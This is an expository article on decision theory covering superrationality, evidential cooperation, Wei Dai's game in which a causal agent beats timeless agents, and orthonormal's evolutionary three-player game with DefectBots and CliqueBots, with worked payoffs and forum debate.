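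Many people objected to Hofstadter that a player who rolls badly has no chance of winning without volunteering, and so might as well send a telegram anyway. This is a good argument for a causal reasoner, because in the three-copy game there is a 4/9 chance that neither of the others has volunteered. But copies with bad rolls would all accept the same argument, so all three would volunteer and nobody would win. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores the die never really decided to follow it. UDT gives a more precise reason to follow it. Before the roll, a policy of obeying the die gives you a 4/27 chance of winning, compared with zero for a policy of volunteering whatever you roll.

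Copies with labels can coordinate without a die. Suppose each copy sees a different number from 1 to 3, and all follow the policy "volunteer if your number is 1". Exactly one copy volunteers every time, so before seeing the numbers, each has a 1/3 chance of winning, more than twice its chance with the die. A version of UDT that compares complete policies can find this one.

Players who are not exact copies may have trouble choosing the same policy. In Oesterheld's variant of the Platonia dilemma, exactly five of twenty players must reply. If each player replies at random with the same probability, they succeed at most about 20% of the time. If their letters are numbered, they can always succeed by following the same rule about which five numbers should reply. Exact copies could settle on any five numbers, but players who only think alike need a choice that stands out, such as 1 to 5. Game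 theorists call such a choice a Schelling point.

In the three-player dilemma, the copies do worse on average if they use labels to pick one defector than if they all cooperate. If copy 1 defects while the others cooperate, the three payoffs total 14 instead of 18. Before seeing the labels, each copy would therefore expect 4.67 from this policy and 6 from universal cooperation. Someone who already knows their label might still hope to be the exception. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who reasons that everyone should cooperate "unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to favor Dennis, and if each makes the same exception for themselves, they will all defect.

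### Formal models of superrationality

Tohmé and Viglizzo, like Fourny, define superrational play using the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move. They call a move "superrationally justifiable" if its outcome is the best of these for every player. Every symmetric game has at least one such move, because players who all make the same move get equal payoffs. They also restrict which choices the players consider possible, to model beliefs that would lead players to choose such a move. A causalist will ask why the players should accept that restriction. The definition also gives no useful advice to two copies who know that the third player will defect.

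In an asymmetric game, the definition can fail to recommend any move, and its advice can depend on how we describe the moves. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Neither "both choose boxing" nor "both choose ballet" is best for both of them, so neither move is superrationally justifiable. If we instead call the moves "my favorite" and "your favorite", the game becomes symmetric. The definition then recommends that each person toss a coin, and they meet half the time.

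*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games by assuming that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they did. The procedure finds the highest payoff each player can guarantee, removes every outcome that gives any player less than their guaranteed payoff, and repeats this with the remaining outcomes. If exactly one outcome is left at the end, it is the solution.

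This works for a two-player dilemma with unequal stakes, in which Bill's payoffs are 6, 5, 1 and 0 and Rose's are 6, 2, 1 and 0. Each can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the outcomes in which one of them gets 0 are eliminated first. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees Bill 5 and Rose 2, so mutual defection is eliminated too.

In the three-player dilemma, however, the procedure removes everything:

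1. Defecting guarantees 2, so all outcomes with exactly one cooperator go, because that cooperator gets 0.
2. Cooperating now guarantees 3, while defecting still guarantees only 2, so universal defection goes.
3. The remaining outcomes have at most one defector. Defecting now guarantees 8, so each player rejects every outcome except the one in which they alone defect. No outcome is acceptable to all three.

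The method assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes, but tiny changes to the payoffs would ensure this without affecting these steps. Fourny proves that a game has at most one solution and that no other outcome is better for everyone, but notes that some games have no solution.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use a weaker test, which Fourny compares with superrationality in another paper. Their test excludes a move only if the most you could get from it is less than the least you could get from another move. In the three-player dilemma, cooperating yields 0 to 6 and defecting yields 2 to 8, so the test excludes neither.

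Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibrium" is closer to EDT. It assigns joint probabilities to everyone's moves, so learning one player's move can change what you expect of the others. The probabilities form an equilibrium if every move a player might make has at least as high an expected value, conditional on that move, as any alternative. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) extends the concept to players who are unsure of each other's aims.

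Universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the three-player dilemma. But Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if everyone does at least as well in it as in a Nash equilibrium. Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium that gives everyone 2, so five of the game's eight outcomes qualify: universal cooperation, universal defection and the three outcomes with a single defector. Dependency equilibria therefore show which beliefs would make cooperating rational, but not whether you should hold them.

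### Voting

A single vote rarely decides a large election, but your decision to vote may be evidence about what many other people will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma facing a candidate's supporters, in which your vote will be futile if few of the others vote and unnecessary if many do.

Suppose you value a win for your candidate at $10,000 and the time it takes to vote at $10, and each extra vote raises the chance of winning by one in a million. Your own vote is worth one cent, so CDT recommends staying at home. Suppose also that 200,000 fellow supporters are each one percentage point more likely to vote if you vote. Your voting is evidence of 2,000 extra votes, which are worth $20, so EDT recommends voting.

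Even if the supporters are very similar, they shouldn't necessarily all vote. Oesterheld imagines a country of superrational citizens who want to keep a minority party out of power but would rather not spend the day at the polls. As in the volunteer game, their best plan is for each to vote with some probability, which depends on how much trouble voting is and how bad it would be if the minority won.

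The main difficulty is that your vote may also be evidence about whether your opponents vote. If 200,000 of the other candidate's supporters decide much as you do, and are also one percentage point more likely to vote if you do, the extra votes on the two sides cancel out and your own vote is worth one cent again. Oesterheld's example avoids this problem because the minority's choices are unrelated to everyone else's, but in real elections, supporters of both sides hear the same arguments about whether voting is worthwhile.

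Voters may also know too much about each other for EDT to recommend cooperating. In an example from Oesterheld, a postal worker who has learned to predict replies to the twenty-player game almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice is then hardly any further evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends defecting, as it would if you heard that everyone else was cooperating. UDT, which does not update on the prediction, could still recommend cooperating. For a voter who follows EDT, a very accurate turnout forecast would have the same effect as the postal worker's prediction.

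### Cooperation among very many distant agents

Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrational cooperation are usually not met on Earth, and applies the idea to the rest of the universe instead, a proposal now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but are too far away to communicate with us. Some of them have different aims from ours and care about what happens everywhere, including here. If we help their aims when we give up little by doing so, that is evidence that they help ours.

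For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering is left. They could make a small further reduction, worth 1 to them, or do something worth 100 to distant agents who value art or knowledge. An art lover elsewhere may face the opposite choice, in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering.

Suppose the choices of n such agents match perfectly. Each can either gain u for their own aims or give v to each of k agents chosen at random from the group. If they all give, each receives k × v on average, so giving is better when k × v > u. Neither the size of the group nor the number of free riders outside it affects this condition.

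The match between agents' choices does not have to be perfect if there are enough agents. Oesterheld supposes that your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, so it is evidence of ten million extra cooperators.

Treutlein gives an example in which cooperation makes sense only in a large enough group. Each player is equally likely to have either of two sets of values, and players with the same values always act alike. A player can cooperate, which produces 2 units of value for each set, or act selfishly, which produces 3 for their own set and none for the other. With two players, cooperating has an expected value of at most 4, and acting selfishly has an expected value of 4.5. If all the players' choices match, each extra player adds 2 to the value of cooperating and 1.5 to the value of acting selfishly, so the two options are equally good with three players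 and cooperating is better with four or more.

The main objection is that nobody knows how strong the dependence is. Treutlein lists this as an open problem, especially for humans, whose source code we can't inspect. With a billion agents, a dependence of 1% makes a large difference compared with zero, and we can't observe distant agents to find out which is right. Our choices may be evidence only about near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values and so have little to trade with us. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory.

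Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld argues that this can't be common. If Ann always does the opposite of you, and Ben always does the opposite of Ann, then Ben always does the same as you. This is a good reason to doubt that most dependences are strongly negative, but it doesn't show that most are positive.

The agents would also have to agree, without communicating, on whom to help. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can help each other and a third player a lot, but the third can do little in return. A standard bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. If the first two help only each other, they get 5 each and the third gets 3, so they have a reason to exclude the third. In another example, two players raise their own payoffs from 5 to 8 by working together, but this cuts the third player's payoff from 15 to 5.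 In the giving form, by contrast, any cooperation between two players also benefits the third.

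## Why does a causal agent do best among timeless agents when pairing is random?

In August 2009, Wei Dai described a three-player game in which only two players meet, and neither knows which player they have met. Anyone who can choose which kind of agent to send into this game does better by sending a causal one, even though timeless agents get more than causal agents when each kind plays its own copies.

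### The game

Omega, an imaginary being who runs such games, has written two programs that follow TDT and can't modify themselves. One is built to maximize paperclips and the other staples, so neither gains from the other's payoff. You know how both work and write a third program, whose code they then read. Omega picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. Neither player knows which of the other two it is facing.

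Suppose you submit a program that follows CDT. It will defect, because defecting is dominant. Each of Omega's programs chooses as though it were setting the output of a computation that both of them run, so it expects the other to make the same move. If it plays, it has an equal chance of facing the other TDT program or yours:

- **Cooperate:** ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5
- **Defect:** ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

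Omega's programs therefore cooperate, and yours gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a TDT program instead, all three cooperate.

| You submit | Your program gets, when it plays | Each of Omega's programs gets on average, when it plays |
|---|---|---|
| A CDT program | 6 | 2.5 |
| A TDT program | 5 | 5 |

Submitting the CDT program is the best choice whichever theory you follow. Omega's programs read what you submit, so your choice affects them causally, and its consequences are the same under CDT and TDT.

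Your program wins because there are two TDT programs. Each gives the other a reason to cooperate, and your program benefits from that. If it faced a single TDT program that had read its code, both would defect and get 1. Your program's win doesn't come from good reasoning, since a program that always defects would also get 6.

### When timeless agents stop cooperating

Let q be the probability that a timeless agent's opponent is causal. If the timeless agents all make the same move, cooperating is worth 5(1 − q) to each of them and defecting is worth 1. They therefore cooperate when q is below 0.8. In Dai's game q is 0.5, so they cooperate.

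For other payoffs, the condition is q < (R − P) / (R − S). The temptation payoff T doesn't appear in it, because a timeless agent can't defect while the other timeless agents cooperate.

The timeless agents do worse than the causal agent only because they don't know whom they are facing. If Omega told them, they would cooperate with each other and defect against a CDT program. A CDT program would then get 1 and a TDT program 5, so you would submit the TDT program.

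Even an imperfect test can be enough. Suppose each of Omega's programs gets a test result about its opponent that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If both programs defect whenever the test indicates a causal opponent, they average 2.75 instead of 2.5, and your CDT program gets only 1.5. But if the test is right less than 80% of the time, they do better to ignore it, because they lose more by mistakenly defecting against each other than they gain by defecting against your program.

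The result also depends on how closely the moves of Omega's two programs are linked. If δ is the dependence between them, each cooperates only if 5 × δ / 2 > 1, so δ must be above 0.4. Dai assumes that δ is 1, although the programs have different goals. But *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that FDT agents who are similar but not identical may fail to cooperate. If Omega's programs weren't similar enough, they would both defect and your CDT program would get 1.

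### Would a timeless agent replace its own theory?

Now suppose you follow TDT, play in person, and can rewrite your own decision procedure before Omega's programs read it. You get 5 if you stay as you are and 6 if you become an agent that defects. Omega's programs can't modify themselves, so your decision to change doesn't imply that they will change. Dai concluded that you would give up TDT, and therefore that TDT is not reflectively consistent.

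A theory is reflectively consistent if its followers would not choose to replace it. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust*, a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. This criticism is awkward for supporters of TDT because they make it against CDT. Yudkowsky argues that causal and evidential agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate timeless agents on a large class of problems.

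The game is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that FDT agents get more of what they want, because here the causal agent gets the most. TDT still recommends the better move for Omega's programs, since they get 2.5 by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting. The objection is that you would rather be the causal agent than one of these programs.

Yudkowsky replied that a TDT agent should never need to turn itself into a CDT agent, because any reason to do so would also be a reason to defect. Dai answered that rewriting yourself differs from just defecting because Omega's programs read your code, and an agent that has rewritten itself looks the same to them as one that was always a CDT agent.

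### Is the game a fair test?

Yudkowsky had claimed that TDT was reflectively consistent only for problems in which your payoff depends on the type of decision you make and not otherwise on your algorithm. He thought Dai's game fell outside this class. Omega's programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, so the same move can have different payoffs. If a TDT program defected, the others would defect too and it would get 1, whereas a CDT program that defects gets 6.

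However, no rule of the game rewards or punishes a program for using a particular algorithm. Omega's programs would cooperate with either program you might submit. They would even cooperate with a program that always cooperated, since cooperating would then be worth 5 and defecting 3.5. A TDT program gets less from defecting only because its move is linked to theirs, and TDT's supporters usually count that link as an advantage.

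Excluding the game also makes the theory's success less impressive. Yudkowsky and Soares later claimed that FDT works equally well with one agent or many. That claim is hard to defend while setting aside games in which other players respond to how an agent decides.

### Could the timeless agents deter you?

Yudkowsky also suggested that Omega's programs might defect whenever you submit a CDT program, to give you a reason to submit a TDT one. You would then get 1 with a CDT program and 5 with a TDT program. If the threat led you to submit a TDT program, Omega's programs would also get 5 each.

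Suppose the threat makes you submit a TDT program with probability h, and that you otherwise submit a CDT one. Each of Omega's programs then gets 5h + (1 − h) on average, compared with 2.5 for always cooperating, so the threat is worth making if h is above 0.375.

Once the programs have read a CDT program's code, carrying out the threat to defect gets them 1 instead of 2.5, so a TDT agent that takes what it has read as given would cooperate. A UDT agent could carry out the threat, because it follows the policy that looked best before it read anything.

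A threat also works only if someone can respond to it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the causal agent might come from evolution or random chance, which wouldn't respond to incentives. The participant imagined two large populations of TDT agents. Alice is born into one and follows TDT, while Bob is born into the other with a mutation that makes him follow CDT. Both play many dilemmas with neighbors who can't tell them apart from anyone else, and Bob gets about 6 a game while Alice gets 5. A threat couldn't have prevented Bob from following CDT, because nobody chose his theory.

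Dai tried to make the threat impossible by changing the scenario so that Omega writes its programs after you write yours. Omega builds your program's code into their beliefs as a given, and they don't know that you exist. Yudkowsky replied that they might infer that you do. In his view, submitting a CDT program is itself defecting, and the TDT programs could realize this.

If you can rewrite yourself as a causal agent, Omega's programs can threaten to defect if you do, and you can resolve to do it anyway. Dai argued that you would win if everyone knew that Omega mostly picks agents who were causal from the start. The programs see only your final code, so they would have to punish every causal agent to punish you, and most causal agents would not have responded to the threat. One reply was that if many timeless agents disguised themselves this way, a causal agent's code would become evidence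 of a disguise, which would give the programs more reason to carry out the threat.

### Other people who submit programs

Yudkowsky asked how two TDT programs came to be in the game if submitting a CDT program is always sensible. Suppose three people each submit a program, and each program knows which theories the others follow. If the other two people submit TDT programs, a CDT program gets you 6 and a TDT program gets you 5. If they both submit CDT programs, you get 1 either way, since even a TDT program would defect.

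Let m be the probability that the other two make the same choice as you, and suppose that otherwise they both make the opposite choice. Submitting a TDT program is worth 5m + (1 − m), and a CDT program is worth m + 6(1 − m). The TDT program is better if m is above 5/9, or about 0.56. So people who reason alike about which program to submit face much the same problem as the programs.

Dai's original game avoids this problem because Omega wrote the other two programs, and they stay the same whatever you decide. Yudkowsky's point limits what follows from the game but doesn't change the best choice within it. He accepted that you might get away with defecting if you belonged to a small group whose members' choices matched each other's but not those of a larger group. But he doubted that anyone could leave a large group on purpose, because others in it would have the same idea for the same reasons.

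### Who moves first?

Deterrence works only if you take the programs' response as given when you choose what to submit, while your own plan works only if they take your submission as given. Game theorists usually use the order of moves in time to decide who takes whose choice as given. But timeless agents can respond to moves that others haven't made yet, so Dai suggested that they need a logical order instead.

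In Dai's proposal, the order of moves depends on who can simulate whom. If Ann can work out exactly what Ben will do, but he can't do the same for her, Ben moves first. He can treat her choice as a response to his, while she has to take his choice as fixed.

Computing power can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A driver too simple to do anything but go straight has the same advantage over an opponent who can predict this. Dai found the result suspicious, because a rational agent with more computing power can always choose to use less of it. Yudkowsky added that an agent with too little computing power couldn't work out what a TDT opponent would do, and so couldn't follow TDT at all.

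Moving second isn't always worse. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the other always wins. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and then make the best reply. It proves that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate can benefit only the simulator. In the following game, this ability benefits only the other player. The row player is the simulator, and their payoff comes first.

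| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is dominant for the column player, so the row player chooses bottom and gets 2. If the row player is certain to simulate, the column player knows that left will lead to bottom, for a payoff of 1, and right to top, for a payoff of 2. The column player therefore chooses right, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

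Simulation can also help both sides. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice can let a company's AI invest her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each make $25,000, but the company could instead program it to take everything. She won't trust it without checking. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company programs it to cooperate 93% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

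In a two-player dilemma, this kind of simulation makes no difference, because the best reply to either move is to defect. But Dai described a dilemma in which extra computing power does harm. Two similar UDT agents move in turn, and the follower can simulate the leader exactly. Once the follower knows the leader's move, it may stop treating the leader's choice as linked to its own, and so defect. If the leader expects this, it defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 5.

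One participant objected that the follower could prove general facts about the leader without simulating every step, and had no reason to provoke mutual defection. Dai replied that in the existing version of UDT, a separate part of the program, which UDT doesn't optimize, determines how the agent reasons about mathematics. Under UDT, an agent shouldn't let its observations change its policy, but the theory doesn't yet specify which calculations should also leave the policy unchanged.

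Even if UDT did specify this, two UDT agents could still conflict. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* explains that a UDT agent in effect decides before other agents do. When two UDT agents meet, they must decide at the same time, without looking at each other's decisions. In chicken, if each expects the other to adapt, both go straight and crash. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes the same incentive to commit first in bargaining, where someone who waits to learn the other's demand can no longer influence it by committing to their own. It also notes that fair demands are less risky, because more kinds of agents will accept them.

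Yudkowsky answered that both players want to move first, so probably neither will. He also suggested ignoring most threats and responding only to offers you want to encourage. This would discourage drivers from throwing away their steering wheels. But it weakens his case for deterrence, because someone who ignores threats will submit the CDT program even if Omega's programs threaten to defect at a loss of 1.5 each.

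### A few causal agents in a large population

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, restates the problem without Omega or anyone who submits a program. Most members of a population follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody knows who the causal agents are. They pair up at random to play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. With the same payoffs and a proportion q of causal agents, the two kinds of agent get the following on average.

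| Proportion of causal agents | Timeless agents get | Causal agents get |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

As long as q is below 0.8, a causal agent gets exactly 1 more than a timeless one, because both are equally likely to meet a cooperator. Dai concludes that causal agents don't always have a reason to become more like UDT agents, which removes a major argument for UDT.

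One commenter on Dai's post compared the causal agents to people who can get away with cheating while everyone else thinks they can't. On this view, you benefit when others wrongly think that their choices are linked to yours. Dai replied that nobody in the population is mistaken. The timeless agents know how many causal agents there are and cooperate because it is still the better choice for them.

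Another commenter thought the advantage came from belonging to a smaller group. Suppose each of two groups chooses the move that maximizes its own members' average payoff. If a group makes up a proportion s of the population, its cooperation gains each member 5s and loses each member 1, so it cooperates only if s is above 20%. A group of 10% would defect and get 5.5 per member, just as causal agents would, while the other 90% would cooperate and get 4.5.

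This explains how a minority can benefit, but causal agents would still defect at 30% of the population, where a coordinated group would cooperate. As Dai pointed out, a small minority of timeless agents gets no similar advantage. If causal agents are the large majority, the few timeless agents defect too, and everyone gets 1.

A UDT agent can't get the same advantage just by learning that it is in a minority. Suppose everyone follows UDT, but 1% wake up in red rooms and the rest in blue rooms. Those in red rooms could get 5.95 by defecting. But before anyone knows their room, a policy of defecting in red rooms has an expected payoff of 4.96, compared with 5 for always cooperating, so UDT agents cooperate in both kinds of room.

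Some commenters questioned whether it matters that the timeless agents get less than the causal agents. If falling behind would let the causal agents take over, the timeless agents have a reason to defect, which leaves everyone with a payoff of 1. If the timeless agents care only about their own payoffs in this game, they should prefer 4.5 to 1, even though the causal agents get 5.5.

A more technical explanation is that the strongest guarantee for UDT doesn't cover this game. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows that if all players have the same utility function, nobody can gain by being the only one to abandon UDT. Any change that helped one player would help them all, but UDT already gives them the highest expected utility they can reach. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defecting gains 1 while the other loses 5, so this argument doesn't apply.

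Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, offered a different solution in the comments. In Kosoy's model, each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee its members what they demand. If three identical agents play Dai's game, they all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect. A causal agent could therefore adopt Kosoy's theory, lower its demands much more slowly than the others, and still get 6.

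Kosoy thinks no theory can do best against every opponent. In a game of chicken, for example, a rock in the road beats even an ideal decision theory, because any sensible driver swerves to avoid it. Dai replied that CDT, unlike a rock, is a decision theory, and a CDT agent can ask whether it has any reason to change. Dai found Kosoy's solution plausible if the mathematics works out, but unsatisfying if the choice of how stubborn to be is arbitrary. Kosoy accepts that this choice depends on the agent's prior, and thinks no single prior is correct.

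## Why do defectors survive among timeless agents playing in threes?

In Dai's game, causal agents profit because timeless agents don't know whom they are facing. In August 2011, a writer using the name orthonormal described a three-player game in which defectors still profit, even though everyone reads the other players' source code before choosing. If a large population starts with both timeless agents and defectors, the defectors end up making up half of it.

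### The game

Omega picks three agents at random from a population, wipes their memories of earlier games and shows each one the source code of the other two. Each agent then privately chooses to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are children, near-copies of the agent that use the same decision theory. Cooperating gives each of the other two players 3 children, and defecting gives the player 2 children of its own. The children replace the three players in the population, and Omega picks again.

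This is the giving form with b = 3 and d = 2. Each agent wants only to have as many children as possible. It doesn't care about its grandchildren or about other agents with the same decision theory, so it has no reason to cooperate for the sake of relatives.

At first, the population contains two kinds of agent. Timeless agents follow TDT. DefectBots are programs that always defect, as a CDT agent would in this game. As in a single play, two timeless agents cooperate even if the third player is a DefectBot.

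| The three players | Each timeless agent has | Each DefectBot has |
|---|---|---|
| Three timeless agents | 6 children | – |
| Two timeless agents, one DefectBot | 3 | 8 |
| One timeless agent, two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |
| Three DefectBots | – | 2 |

In the second row, the timeless agents know which player is the DefectBot, but they can't keep it from benefiting when they cooperate. A player who cooperates helps both of the others, so neither timeless agent can help the other without also helping the DefectBot.

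### Why the population settles at half and half

Let s be the share of timeless agents. An agent's two partners are both timeless with probability s², one of each kind with probability 2s(1 − s), and both DefectBots with probability (1 − s)². The two kinds of agent therefore have the following average numbers of children:

- **Timeless agent:** 6s² + 3 × 2s(1 − s) + 2(1 − s)² = 6s + 2(1 − s)²
- **DefectBot:** 8s² + 2(1 − s²) = 2 + 6s²

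| Timeless share | Timeless agents average | DefectBots average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| 25% | 2.63 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 4.63 | 5.38 |
| 90% | 5.42 | 6.86 |

Between timeless agents and DefectBots, whichever type is in the minority has more children, so the population moves towards an even split.

If both of its partners are timeless, a DefectBot has 8 children, while a timeless agent in its place would have 6. If only one partner is timeless, the timeless agent has 3 and the DefectBot has 2, because the timeless partner cooperates with another timeless agent but has no reason to cooperate with two DefectBots. If neither partner is timeless, both have 2. The DefectBot's lead of 2 in the first case balances the timeless agent's lead of 1 in the second when the second case is twice as likely, which happens at s = 1/2.

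DefectBots considerably reduce the timeless agents' growth. Orthonormal put the timeless agents' rate of reproduction at less than 30% of what it would be in a population without DefectBots. This figure compares the total number of timeless children per game, which is 5.25 in the evenly split population and 18 in a wholly timeless one. But only half the players in the split population are timeless, so each timeless agent averages 3.5 children per game, which is 58% of the 6 it would have in a wholly timeless population.

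Neither kind of agent ever disappears, since every player has at least 2 children. Both kinds keep growing in number, and only their shares of the population rise or fall.

The timeless agents would do much better in pairs. With the same b and d, a timeless agent that can read its partner's code averages 2 + s children and a DefectBot always has 2, so the DefectBots' share shrinks towards zero. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of programs. In its simulations, populations of eight programs read each other's code and played one-shot dilemmas in random pairs, and a program's share grew whenever it earned more than the average. One of the eight always defected, and universal defection was a possible equilibrium, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

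In some of these populations, the only survivor was a program that cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. In most, that program survived alongside two others, including one that always cooperates. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. Being able to recognize defectors is therefore much more useful in pairs than in threes.

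### How a bigger temptation removes the free riders

The even split depends on the payoffs. For any b greater than d, a timeless agent with one timeless partner and one DefectBot has b − d more children than a DefectBot would have in its place. With two timeless partners, it has d fewer. On average, timeless agents are therefore ahead by

2s(1 − s)(b − d) − s²d

This is zero when

s = 2(b − d) / (2b − d)

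With b = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives a timeless share of 1/2. Orthonormal also considered a version with b = 201 and d = 200. The share is then 2/202, or 1/101, so DefectBots outnumber timeless agents by 100 to 1.

Surprisingly, the timeless agents would take over if the reward for defecting, d, were slightly higher than b, the amount a cooperator gives each other player. If d is between b and 2b, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because three cooperators get 2b each and three defectors get d each. But two timeless agents can no longer gain by cooperating when the third player is a DefectBot, since each would get b instead of d. They therefore cooperate only if all three players are timeless. A DefectBot then always gets d, while a timeless agent averages d + s²(2b − d), which is more.

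| d, with b = 3 | Timeless share in the long run | Average children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.84 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 2.9 | 6% | 2.92 |
| 4 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 6 |
| 5 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 6 |

In the 100-to-1 case, raising the reward for defecting from 200 to 202 would turn a population that is 99% DefectBots into one that is almost entirely timeless. The timeless agents reason the same way in both versions. They do better with the larger reward because two of them can no longer profit from an arrangement that also benefits a free rider.

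### CliqueBots

Orthonormal then added a third kind of agent, the CliqueBot, which cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots. With b = 3 and d = 2, CliqueBots take over from both timeless agents and DefectBots.

CliqueBots and timeless agents differ most when two of the same kind meet an outsider. Two timeless agents cooperate, so they have 3 children each, and the outsider has 8 if it defects. Two CliqueBots defect, so they have 2 children each, and a defecting outsider also has 2. Each CliqueBot therefore has one child fewer than a timeless agent would, but the defecting outsider has six fewer.

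Let z be the share of CliqueBots. A CliqueBot defects unless both of its partners are CliqueBots, in which case it cooperates and has 6 children instead of 2. It therefore averages 4z² more children than a DefectBot, for a total of 2 + 6s² + 4z². Timeless agents still average 6s + 2(1 − s)², because they treat CliqueBots as they treat DefectBots.

| DefectBots | Timeless agents | CliqueBots | DefectBots average | Timeless agents average | CliqueBots average |
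|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 25% | 1% | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.38 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| One third | One third | One third | 2.67 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 2.24 | 2.48 | 4.20 |

Timeless agents have more children than CliqueBots only when

z² + (s − 1/4)² < 1/16

On a graph with axes s and z, this region is a half-disc around the point where 25% of the population is timeless and nobody is a CliqueBot. It covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures, though Orthonormal called it tiny.

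However, the timeless agents can't last. While they have more children than the others, their share rises towards one half, where they lose their lead over the DefectBots. CliqueBots always have slightly more children than DefectBots, so at that point they lead both. As CliqueBots replace the DefectBots, they meet each other more often and their lead grows. Once the DefectBots have almost gone, CliqueBots average at least 0.875 more children than timeless agents, whatever the shares of the two.

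CliqueBots take over very slowly at first. When the population is 50% timeless agents, 49% DefectBots and 1% CliqueBots, the CliqueBots average only 0.0004 more children than the others. If every agent plays once per generation, their share takes more than 3,000 generations to rise from 1% to 2%. In a finite population, they might die out by chance despite this advantage. But once they are common they are hard to replace, because a newcomer nearly always meets two CliqueBots and has only 2 children, while CliqueBots typically have 6.

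CliqueBots don't win so reliably in pairs. With b = 3 and d = 2, CliqueBots and timeless agents both cooperate only with their own kind, so whichever starts out more numerous grows faster. *The Darwin Pregame* simulates a different two-player game, in which CliqueBots faced two kinds of program that cooperated with each other. One kind gave in to the CliqueBots and the other punished them. The CliqueBots took over when they made up 28% of the population and the programs that gave in made up 31%. When the programs that gave in made up 30%, the CliqueBots disappeared. In both this game and orthonormal's, the CliqueBots' success depends on how many of the other programs let them profit.

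### Did the timeless agents have the wrong goal?

Orthonormal asked why TDT's followers lose this game if TDT is such a good theory. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a follow-up from September 2011, orthonormal answered that the agents were shortsighted. The game measures their success over many generations, but each agent cares only about its own children. Letting a DefectBot profit gets an agent more children now, but means its descendants will face more DefectBots. If timeless agents cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when all three players were timeless, and would outcompete the DefectBots.

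This is correct if there are enough later generations. Suppose the population starts evenly split and every agent plays once per generation. If the timeless agents exclude DefectBots, they average 2 + 4s² children and DefectBots have 2. In the first generation, each timeless agent therefore has 3 children instead of the 3.5 it would have without excluding them. The table shows the average number of descendants per original timeless agent in each later generation.

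| Generation | If timeless agents cooperate with any partner of their kind | If they cooperate only in all-timeless games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 150 | 203 |
| 5 | 525 | About 1,100 |

Excluding DefectBots puts the timeless agents ahead from the fourth generation. Orthonormal acknowledged that agents might still let the DefectBots profit if they expected the game to end sooner, or if they cared much less about later generations than earlier ones.

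Against CliqueBots, farsighted timeless agents have what orthonormal called "at least a fair fight". Each kind now cooperates only with itself, so the larger group grows faster. The timeless agents do better if the population also includes CooperateBots, programs that always cooperate. Two timeless agents who meet a CooperateBot can cooperate and have 6 children each. Two CliqueBots in the same position would defect because the third player isn't one of them, and would have only 5 each.

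A commenter called wedrifid thought that shortsightedness was only part of the explanation and that the timeless agents hadn't lost. They were told to have as many children as possible and did so, but orthonormal then judged them by their share of the population. Another commenter pointed out that this treats the game as zero-sum, which a prisoner's dilemma is not. The timeless agents would take a larger share if they all became CliqueBots, just as they would make more paperclips if they all became paperclip makers, but neither is their goal.

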